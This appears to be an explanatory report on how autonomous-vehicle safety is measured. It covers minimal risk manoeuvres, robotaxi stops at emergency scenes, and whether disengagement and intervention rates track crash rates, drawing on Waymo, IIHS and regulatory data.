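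Developers can check part of a simulator directly. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restored 3,000 saved points and confirmed that the arm repeated its original movement exactly. But a stricter test revealed a mismatch in the simulated camera images, and they had to rerun the affected attempts. The taxi company could similarly replay drives without interventions and check that the simulated taxi ended up where the real one did. That would test how well the simulator models the taxi, but not how well it models a cyclist's reaction to a taxi that fails to brake.

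The company can observe some counterfactuals on real roads, without a simulator. It can run a new monitor silently while a safety driver supervises, and record when the monitor would have intervened. If the driver does nothing and the trip continues safely, the alarm was false in the outcome sense. This gives a good estimate of f. It doesn't give h, because the driver will take over in the most dangerous cases, and the company will again have to replay the takeover in a simulator.

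## Whether stopping the vehicle makes it safe

The invented taxi company assumed that 99% of its minimal risk manoeuvres (MRMs) would end in a safe place. To check this, it has to decide which stops were safe, and it can't do that from a log entry showing only that the vehicle stopped. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, distinguish the minimal risk condition (MRC) in which an MRM ends from a safe state, which poses no unreasonable risk. A vehicle can reach an MRC without being in a safe state, because the least dangerous option available may still be too dangerous.

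### Risk during the manoeuvre

Suppose a taxi is travelling at 30 miles per hour when a sensor fails, and it brakes at 8 metres per second squared. A car is following 1.5 seconds behind, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The taxi stops in about 11 metres, and the car hits it at about 15 miles per hour. If the taxi had braked at 3 metres per second squared, the car would have stayed at least about 13 metres behind. Gentle braking is therefore better if the road ahead is clear, but a taxi with a failed sensor may be unable to detect whether it is.

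In earlier work, several of the same researchers simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied the braking force and the following driver's reaction time, and concluded that this fallback can be unsafe under their assumptions. Brettin and colleagues add that a vehicle that stops without analysing its surroundings has not performed a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM), though it may reach a minimal risk condition (MRC) by luck.

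Their main example is a car that reaches roadworks it cannot handle and calls a remote driver. The connection fails halfway through, so the remote driver can no longer steer. The automated driving system (ADS) is outside the conditions it was designed for, so neither can be relied on to stop the car properly. They propose allowing remote driving only where the vehicle could still carry out an adequate minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) by itself.

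Hard braking can also injure a test driver or passenger without a collision, and a developer that counts only collisions would miss the injury. Hively (2026), in *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*, lists sudden stops among the problems some robotaxi riders have experienced.

### Where the vehicle stands, and for how long

Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles: Challenging transition from Minimal Risk Condition*, examine what happens after a privately owned automated car stops and what a remote operator should do next. They list nearly 30 reasons for an MRM, from a power failure to a passenger grabbing the controls. The first four rows of the table summarise their reasoning. The last row draws on *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026), a survey of incidents in which automated vehicles stopped badly or failed to cooperate with people.

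| Place | Main risk | What should happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway, live lane | Traffic approaches much faster than the stopped car | Check immediately whether the car can drive on or limp to the shoulder |
| Motorway, hard shoulder | Usually low, but rejoining fast traffic is dangerous | Often stay and wait for recovery |
| Urban or rural road, live lane | Lower than on a motorway, because speeds differ less | Move aside if the fault allows it |
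| Urban or rural road, out of the lane | Low | Arrange collection without hurry |
| Emergency scene | Ambulances and fire crews lose time | Clear the way as responders direct |

Kröger and Brettin give no measured probabilities, and they say that better data could change the order of the risks. They also warn that a hard shoulder may not stay safe as traffic changes and may not have room for several vehicles from one fleet.

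The length of the stop matters as much as the place. Suppose that another vehicle has a 1 in 10,000 chance per minute of hitting the taxi while it stands in a lane, and a 1 in 100,000 chance if it stands at the kerb. Limping to the kerb with a damaged sensor carries a one-off risk of 1 in 2,000. If the taxi will be stationary for T minutes, moving it reduces the total risk when

T > 0.0005 / (0.0001 − 0.00001) ≈ 5.6 minutes

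The taxi should stay where it is if help arrives in five minutes, but if help takes two hours, staying in the lane carries a crash risk of about 1.2%, seven times the risk of moving. The right decision therefore depends on how quickly help arrives, and the company may not be able to meet the recovery time it promises.

On 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in traffic across Wuhan. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) cites a police statement that more than 100 cars had halted because of a "system malfunction". One passenger saw a message on the car's screen that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came. Other passengers were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. Some passengers were reportedly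 stuck for nearly two hours (*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, a Reuters report carried by The Standard).

Police reported no injuries. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, says that several following vehicles ran into the stopped cars, and that the cars had stopped on the spot under a "minimal risk strategy" triggered by a lost connection to Baidu's servers. Neither detail appears in the two news reports, so both need confirmation. If the cars did stop for that reason, each did what its designers intended, and a log of completed MRMs would record about 100 successes. The commentary also says that a draft Chinese national standard would require a vehicle to handle a lost connection using its own systems. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents de Wuhan* (San Vicente, 2026) reports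 that by late July China was again allowing robotaxis to operate, after a suspension of several months.

A rate averaged over miles doesn't show whether many taxis stopped at once. The invented company expects 30 MRMs a month across its 100 taxis, and its staff can deal with one a day. A single failure that stopped every taxi would produce more than three months' worth of MRMs in an evening, and nobody would be free to attend to most of them.

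### Stops at emergency scenes

In their survey, Tandon and colleagues describe a robotaxi that stopped in the road near a 2026 shooting in Austin, Texas, in which three people died and 14 went to hospital. The car hit nobody, but it blocked an ambulance until first responders steered it out of the way. They do not report whether the delay affected any patient.

The San Francisco fire department had reported 74 incidents involving robotaxis by August 2023, according to Koopman and Widen (2024) in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*. They note that nobody had definitively shown that earlier incidents of interference harmed a person. This is weak reassurance, because it is very hard to establish that a patient would have survived if the ambulance had arrived two minutes earlier. The counterfactual problem from the previous section applies here too, with the added difficulty that the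 injured person may be a mile from the vehicle and absent from its recordings.

NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, wrote to developers of driverless systems on 8 July about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. It had documented vehicles that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. NHTSA said that a vehicle that cannot interact safely with responders is a danger to the public, and that emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases". It said it would schedule meetings by the end of the month to hear the developers' solutions.

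The letter doesn't identify any companies or include counts, so it can't show how common the problem is or whether it is growing faster than the fleets. It also combines two opposite failures. A car that blocks an ambulance may have stopped when it should have moved, and the stop will appear in the MRM count if it was a fallback. A car that drives past flares into an accident scene should have stopped earlier, but that failure doesn't add to the MRM count.

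The regulator's head, Jonathan Morrison, has also described stops more mildly. Autonomy Global's *Driving Autonomy, Defending Stability* paraphrases him as placing long stops in a lane among "odd but annoying" behaviours, in contrast to more serious ones. Both descriptions can be right, because a ten-minute stop that is a nuisance on an empty side street is dangerous outside a fire station. This is a reason to record where each stop happened.

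### Moving off again

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi braked hard but struck her. According to Koopman and Widen, it stopped, lost track of her, and then pulled to the side of the road, dragging her underneath. Cruise tried to present the crash as an unforeseeable freak event, but Koopman and Widen argue that a vehicle that has just struck someone should not move until it has established where that person is.

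The pull-over did further harm, even though a stop at the roadside is normally better than one in a live lane. Anyone who looked only at the car's final position would have preferred the second stop to the first. A table by Tandon and colleagues cites testimony at a California hearing that the dragging was "initially not fully disclosed", so a safety assessor also needs access to the recording of everything after the first stop.

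Kröger and Brettin explain that European Union rules allow a fully automated vehicle to leave a minimal risk condition (MRC) only after the vehicle's own checks, a human operator, or both have confirmed that the cause is gone. An international standard published in 2024 always requires human involvement before a vehicle resumes its trip. Neither the rules nor the standard covers in detail how to get a faulty vehicle out of the road. Restarting is also dangerous because the operator's connection may drop while the car is between lanes, the original fault may make it swerve, and drivers who expected it to stay still may be surprised when it moves.

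An operator may therefore have to choose between leaving the car in an unacceptable place and moving it at an unacceptable risk. Kröger and Brettin suggest avoiding this choice by keeping automated vehicles off roads where an MRM could not end acceptably, even if the ADS can drive there well. For example, a company might exclude a long bridge with no shoulder. Their suggestion is close to the limit that Brettin and colleagues propose for remote driving. Excluding such roads would probably change the MRM rate little if they are easy to drive on, but it would remove some of the worst places to stop.

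### The case for stopping when uncertain

Tandon and colleagues explain the reasoning behind the usual design. A vehicle that has lost a sensor or suffered a mechanical fault may not detect what is in front of it. Slowing down reduces the chance and force of a collision, and once the vehicle has stopped it can no longer drive into anyone. Stopping also gives a remote operator time to look at the scene. The survey's incidents don't refute this, because they come from news reports and public hearings, where nobody had reason to record stops that worked. They also don't include crashes that stopping may have prevented.

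Continuing to drive may be more dangerous than stopping in a bad place. If a taxi's cameras fail at 30 miles per hour, it travels 13 metres for every second it spends searching for a better place to stop. Kröger and Brettin worked through five causes of minimal risk manoeuvres with small groups of specialists and found that in most cases the vehicle could begin the manoeuvre safely and reach a minimal risk condition. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that human drivers also break down in live lanes and block ambulances.

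This is a good argument for stopping when the vehicle can no longer perceive the road. It is weaker when the vehicle perceives its surroundings well but can't interpret them, such as when a police officer waves it through a red light. The vehicle could then still creep forward or pull aside, and its developer could reduce the need to stop by training it to interpret the gesture.

### Steering instead of braking

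Some manoeuvres reduce risk without ending in a stop. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat, 2026) simulates a car approaching a T-junction where a truck blocks the road. It compares emergency braking with two ways of steering around the truck, an ordinary dodge and a controlled skid, in 1,165 combinations of speed (30 to 72 km/h) and time to collision on a dry road.

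| Response | Collisions avoided | Mean residual impact speed |
|---|---|---|
| Braking only | 45% | 18.9 km/h |
| Dodge | 81% | 9.3 km/h |
| Controlled skid | 81% | 9.0 km/h |

The difference is large, but the comparison may understate how well braking works. Under the study's formula, a car at speed v can stop in time if the time to collision is at least v/(2μg), where μ is the road's friction coefficient and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 60 km/h on a dry road, this is 0.85 seconds. But braking avoided no collisions above about 56 km/h, even though the number of tests at those speeds implies that in some of them the car had well over a second before the collision.

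A car at 60 km/h with 0.4 seconds to spare would still hit the truck at about 44 km/h under full braking, so average impact speeds as low as 9 km/h appear to count every avoided collision as zero. If so, the remaining collisions happened at about 34 km/h on average with braking and 47 km/h with the controlled skid. The skid may have raised this average by preventing the collisions that were easier to avoid, without making any single crash worse. But the halved overall average does not mean that people in the remaining crashes would be hurt less.

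The simulation assumed that the car could detect the truck and the road edges, and the truck always moved at 10 km/h. Arab and colleagues did not vary oncoming traffic. They gave equal weight to each combination of speed and warning time, so the 81% figure is not a forecast for real emergencies. In eight tests of passage width, the dodge failed in every narrow passage, while braking succeeded in half of them. In their hazard analysis, they also note that a needless swerve could cause a rear-end collision or a loss of control, either of which would count as harm in the break-even test for interventions.

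After a successful dodge, the car keeps driving. If a developer counts only completed stops as MRMs, replacing some stops with dodges would lower its MRM rate even if the dodges were no safer.

### Risk passed to other people

Koopman and Widen use stopped robotaxis to argue that the usual definitions of safety are too narrow. ISO 26262, the international standard on malfunctions in vehicle systems, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and a hazard as a potential source of physical harm to people caused by a malfunction. A robotaxi that stops in front of an ambulance reduces its own risk of a crash but increases the risk to the patient. If the robotaxi stopped as its designers intended, the added risk is hard to attribute to a malfunction.

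They propose that a vehicle should count as acceptably safe only if a safety case shows that it meets all its safety constraints. These would normally include a limit on total risk, and could also include limits on particular behaviour or patterns of harm. Losses would include "negative societal externalities", so blocking a fire engine would count as a loss even if nobody could trace an injury to it. They give the example of a system that halves total road deaths while doubling pedestrian deaths. Judged only by total deaths, the system would be a success, but many pedestrians would not consider it acceptably safe.

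For stopped vehicles, they suggest constraints that a developer could test directly. A vehicle might have to leave the travel lanes whenever a fire engine with its lights and siren on is nearby, regardless of the collision risk its software estimates. It might also have to avoid a street where another robotaxi from its fleet is already stuck.

One objection is that the existing vocabulary may be broad enough. ISO 21448 already covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, and NHTSA used one of its terms, "functional insufficiency", in its letter to describe the failure to deal with emergency scenes. But Koopman and Widen expect companies that mainly want to comply with a standard to choose whichever reading costs them least. Conflicts between constraints are a harder problem. A taxi that loses its sensors outside a fire station may have to break the rule against blocking the exit or the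 one against driving blind. A list of constraints doesn't determine which rule to break, so someone still has to compare the risks, but it does at least require developers to include the fire crew in that comparison.

### What to report with an MRM rate

According to earlier work cited by Kröger and Brettin, whether an MRC is acceptable depends on how often the vehicle performs MRMs, how risky its stopping positions are, and how reliably someone resolves the stop. An MRM rate measures only the first of these. Suppose the taxi company's vehicles drive 300,000 miles in each of two districts in one month.

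| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| MRMs | 30 | 30 |
| Stops in a live lane | 4 | 15 |
| Total time in live lanes | 12 minutes | 10 hours |
| Stops that blocked a bus or emergency vehicle | 0 | 3 |
| Stops that made others brake hard or swerve, or led to contact | 2 | 11 |
| Stops that needed a person at the scene to move the taxi | 1 | 9 |

The rate is the same in both districts, but at the 1 in 10,000 risk per minute used earlier, stops in District B would lead to fifty times as many crashes in live lanes. Alongside the rate, a company should therefore publish where each MRM left the vehicle, how long it stayed there, what it obstructed, any secondary conflicts and how it recovered.

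The location of each stop should include the type of road, the speed limit and whether the vehicle was in a lane. The duration should be counted until the vehicle is out of the way, since a remote assistant who answers within ten seconds may still be unable to move it. The report should also give the longest stops and the largest number of vehicles stopped at once, because an average would hide an evening like the one in Wuhan.

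Obstruction and secondary conflicts are harder to count from the vehicle's own data. A taxi that has lost power may record nothing, and its cameras won't show an ambulance that took another street to avoid it. San Francisco's count of 74 incidents came from the fire department. A company could ask local emergency responders for such records and compare them with its own log.

For recovery, the company should state who or what got the vehicle moving, whether it soon needed another MRM, and whether anyone was harmed during the restart. Companies have so far refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene, and in March 2026 Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate their remote operations.

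## Whether rates track crashes on public roads

If a low intervention rate is a sign of safety, companies, cities and software releases with lower rates should have fewer crashes, after allowing for differences in their roads. Apparently nobody has published a test of this, although several studies come close.

### Studies of disengagements and crashes

Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, found a strong correlation between the number of accidents in California's early trials and the miles driven in autonomous mode. A company that drives ten times as far will tend to have ten times as many accidents and disengagements, even if its cars are no better or worse than anyone else's. Because of this difference in exposure, accident and disengagement counts would rise together across companies even if the rates were unrelated.

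According to *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021), Favarò and others found that one in 178 disengagements in California data for 2014 to 2017 led to a crash. This ratio can't reliably convert a disengagement rate into a crash rate, because it varies. In September and October 2017, for example, Cruise reported more crashes than disengagements. The ratio also leaves out crashes in which nobody intervened, and it depends on how cautious the safety drivers are.

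*A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) lists one study of how disengagements and crashes are related. It analyzed single events, looking for factors that make a disengagement without a crash more likely, and did not test whether fleets with lower disengagement rates crash less. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) cites a study in which disengagements per mile tended to fall as test miles accumulated over three years. This is consistent with the rate reflecting progress, but it doesn't involve crashes. The paper also warns that people's ability to supervise a car changes in complex ways as the car improves, which adds noise that is hard to remove.

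Data already exist for a first test of whether disengagement rates track crashes. *Crash and disengagement data of autonomous vehicles on public roads in California* (Sinha, Chand and colleagues, 2021) provides cleaned versions of the state's disengagement reports for 2014 to 2019 and its crash reports up to March 2020 for other researchers to use. Disengagement rates varied enough between companies to be useful for this test. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) gives about 0.1 disengagements per 1,000 miles for Waymo and Cruise over two years from December 2017, 0.2 for Pony.ai and 0.6 for Zoox.

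Four companies are too few, however, to show whether disengagement rates track crash rates. Even if all four had different rates, their ranking by disengagements would match their ranking by crashes one time in 24 by chance. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) adds that the reports don't record the type of road, and that a company testing a new component will have a different rate from one testing a finished vehicle.

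More recent data don't solve the problem, because California's disengagement figures come from testing, whereas the best crash figures come from driverless service, so the two rates cover different miles. No one appears to have tested whether MRMs or remote assistance are linked to crashes, either.

### Waymo's own crash figures

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance on surface streets in the same areas. The intervals in the table are calculated from the counts, with the human rate taken as exact.

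| Crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury, two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
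| Injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |

Rear-end crashes show the smallest reduction and make up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. They are also the crashes a needless intervention is most likely to cause. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* cites a study of California's crash reports in which the most representative pattern was an automated vehicle stopping suddenly and being hit by another vehicle. Waymo's figures don't show how many of the 88 crashes followed a fallback or needless braking. If many did, fewer false alarms would mean fewer crashes, so part of the intervention rate would track harm.

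Even with this much driving, changes from one half-year to the next are hard to detect. An earlier edition of Waymo's figures covers 170.7 million miles up to December 2025. Subtracting it from the June edition, for the four cities that appear in both, leaves about 54 injury crashes in 92 million miles. That is 0.59 per million miles, 18% lower than the 0.71 before. But the 95% interval runs from a 40% fall to a 13% rise, and the calculation assumes that Waymo did not revise its older cases.

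Waymo combines crashes from all its software releases because each release alone would have too few for a reliable comparison. Outsiders therefore can't check whether releases with fewer interventions also had fewer crashes.

### The Insurance Institute's study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published its own comparison in July 2026. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) began with 1,692 federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. They removed duplicates, incidents on private property, crashes during manual driving and events that were not really crashes, which left 736. They then read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved a driverless Waymo.

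Those 64 crashes happened in about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (ratio 0.32, 95% interval 0.25 to 0.40). Teoh and colleagues could not calculate rates for Cruise or Zoox because neither had published the necessary mileage. American companies must report crashes to the federal government but not the miles they drive (IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

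Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind 91% less often than human drivers did (ratio 0.09, interval 0.02 to 0.37). Other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven cars, but the interval (0.35 to 1.03) includes 1, which would mean no difference. The ratio for crashes involving cyclists was 1.19, but it is based on three crashes and is too imprecise (interval 0.38 to 3.69) to support a conclusion.

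The results by city are less precise than the total. The intervals below are calculated from the counts.

| City | Driverless miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 0.24 (0.16–0.34) |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 0.65 (0.42–0.96) |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 0.29 (0.11–0.63) |
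| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 1.03 (0.13–3.74) |

Waymo drove a much larger share of its miles in San Francisco than human drivers did, and a smaller share in Los Angeles, but this difference has little effect on the overall reduction. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each city changes the reduction only from 68% to 67%.

The comparison is not completely independent of Waymo. It uses Waymo's mileage figures, and Teoh and Kidd had already worked with Waymo researchers on guidelines for such studies (Scanlon, Teoh and Kidd, 2025, *RAVE Checklist*). But IIHS selected and judged the crashes itself, and it reached a broadly similar result by a different method.

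### How the baseline changes the ratio

The IIHS result depends heavily on which minor crashes count. Driverless Waymos had 372 crashes in the final sample. Teoh and colleagues judged 25 of them clearly serious enough for a police report and 39 possibly so, and they took the cautious approach of counting both groups. Counting only the 25 would make Waymo's rate 88% lower than the human one, while counting all 372 would make it 83% higher. The latter comparison would be unfair because it would include even the slightest Waymo crashes but only the human crashes that were reported to police.

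The human injury rate depends heavily on where analysts measure it and how they correct it.

| City | Human injury crashes per million miles, IIHS | Human injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Waymo's baseline divided by IIHS's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.95 | 1.5 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 6.71 | 5.3 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.49 | 1.4 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 3.25 | 2.3 |

Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported, so it divides the police-reported figure by 0.68, raising it by about half. That alone could explain the gap between the Waymo and IIHS baselines in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but not in San Francisco. There, IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gave more weight to the streets where its cars drive most, and dense districts have more crashes. Waymo's baseline better reflects where its cars drive, but the IIHS baseline relies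 on fewer assumptions.

These choices reverse the order of the cities. By Waymo's figures, its injury-crash rate is 90% below the human rate in San Francisco, 71% below in Phoenix and 65% below in Los Angeles. By the IIHS figures, San Francisco has the smallest reduction of the three, at about 75%, though this is based on only five injury crashes. If Waymo's cars needed the most interventions per mile in San Francisco, interventions would appear to track crash risk with the IIHS baseline but not with Waymo's.

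Critics also object to using the average driver as the standard. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls "safer than humans" an unlivable standard. Goodall's *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles* (2021) notes that average crash rates include crashes by drunk and distracted drivers. If a sober, attentive driver had half the average crash rate, the IIHS ratio would double to 0.64, and Waymo's cars would still crash 36% less often than that driver. They would lose their advantage only if such a driver crashed less than about a third as often as the average. Waymo says there is no reliable count of the miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate the ratio for such drivers directly.

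Empty cars affect the injury figures too. In 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, nobody was in the robotaxi, so fewer people could be hurt. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as its reduction in injury crashes.

### Tesla's supervised driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can drive an entire trip, but the person in the driver's seat must watch the road, be ready to take over and remain responsible (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026, *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*). Any crash rate Tesla claims for this mode therefore measures the driver and the software together.

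Suppose the software makes an error that would cause a crash once every 10,000 miles, and drivers catch 999 of every 1,000 such errors. The cars then crash once every 10 million miles. An update halves the errors to one every 20,000 miles, but drivers grow to trust the software and catch only 997 in 1,000. Takeovers fall by half, yet the cars now crash once every 6.7 million miles, 50% more often. Without drivers, the updated cars would crash once every 20,000 miles, which can't be determined from either crash rate.

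Comparing supervised driving with ordinary driving raises the baseline problem again, because drivers choose when to switch the automation on. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* examined one manufacturer's claim that its cars crashed 43% less often at a higher level of automation. After adjusting for differences in freeway driving, the paper found a reduction of only 10%.

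The timing of a takeover can also distort the count. If a driver grabs the wheel half a second before impact, the software is no longer in control when the crash happens. Teoh and colleagues counted such crashes as automated in their data on test vehicles, and a fair figure for supervised driving would have to include them too. Similar questions arise for Tesla's robotaxi pilot in Austin, which began in June 2025 with a safety driver in the passenger seat.

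### What it would take to validate a rate

A company with a large driverless fleet could run the missing test of whether intervention rates track crashes. It would need several software releases or periods with clearly different intervention rates, since a rate that barely changes can't predict differences in crashes. It would also need to keep the trigger threshold and the definition of an intervention the same, and to count interventions and crashes over the same miles. Because the ranking of the cities depends on the baseline, the company should compare each city with its own earlier results.

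The hardest requirement to meet is the number of crashes. By the approximation used for interventions, a company needs data on about 49 crashes before a change to detect a halving of the crash rate. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, that means about 73 million miles before the change and as many after it. To detect a 20% fall, Waymo would need about 355 crashes, or 530 million miles, before the change alone. Waymo could therefore detect a large difference between half-years, but not between releases that last a few weeks. The invented taxi company, with 100 vehicles, would take 20 years to drive 73 million miles.

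Including minor crashes would shorten the wait. At the rate of all 372 incidents in the IIHS sample, 49 crashes would occur in fewer than seven million miles. But in 41% of the collisions that Waymo has reported, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mile per hour. Validating an intervention rate against such minor collisions would show only that it predicts another proxy. Federal reporting rules have also excluded many minor incidents since a change in June 2025, so the reported count would fall even if the driving stayed the same.

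The company should write down its prediction before it sees the crash data. For example, it might predict that a release with 30% fewer interventions will have at least 10% fewer injury crashes over the next several hundred million miles. Otherwise it could choose from 21 pairings of an intervention measure (disengagements, MRMs or remote sessions) with one of the seven crash categories in Waymo's table. At the usual 5% significance level, about one pairing would look like a link by chance even if none were real. A successful prediction would apply only to the monitor and supervision that produced it, so the company would have to test the link again if it changed either.

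### When crash data are plentiful

Intervention rates are still useful for a large fleet, because crash counts can take weeks to reveal a bad update. Suppose a fleet normally has ten injury crashes in four weeks, which is roughly what Waymo's mileage in early 2026 implies, and an update doubles the rate. If the company investigates whenever it sees 16 or more crashes in four weeks, it will have a false alarm in about 5% of normal four-week periods and an 84% chance of noticing the fault after four weeks. By then the update will have caused about ten extra injury crashes.

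The same fleet drives about half a million miles a day. At one intervention every 10,000 miles, it normally has about 50 a day, so a jump to 100 after an update would be obvious within a day. The company could then withdraw the update before it knew whether the extra interventions were dangerous. Watching for a rise catches only faults that make the monitor intervene more often, so the count also needs a lower limit, as the taxi company's MRM count has.

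Crash counts also have gaps. To match police records, Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle, even if the vehicle may have contributed. For example, it excludes a crash in which a driver swerves around a stopped robotaxi and hits a cyclist. An MRM log would at least record the stop if a fallback caused it. Crash counts also omit cases in which a vehicle blocks an ambulance without a collision.

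In *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story*, Yarin and Anand (2026), who both worked on safety at the ride-hailing company Lyft, describe harms to passengers that involve no collision. They report that Waymo made almost 100 emergency calls in its first nine months in Austin about passengers who had passed out or could not leave the car. In another case, a robotaxi kept driving while teenagers hung out of its windows. Neither a crash count nor an MRM count would necessarily include such events, because the driving system may have done nothing wrong. A company would have to look for them in its support calls and cabin recordings.
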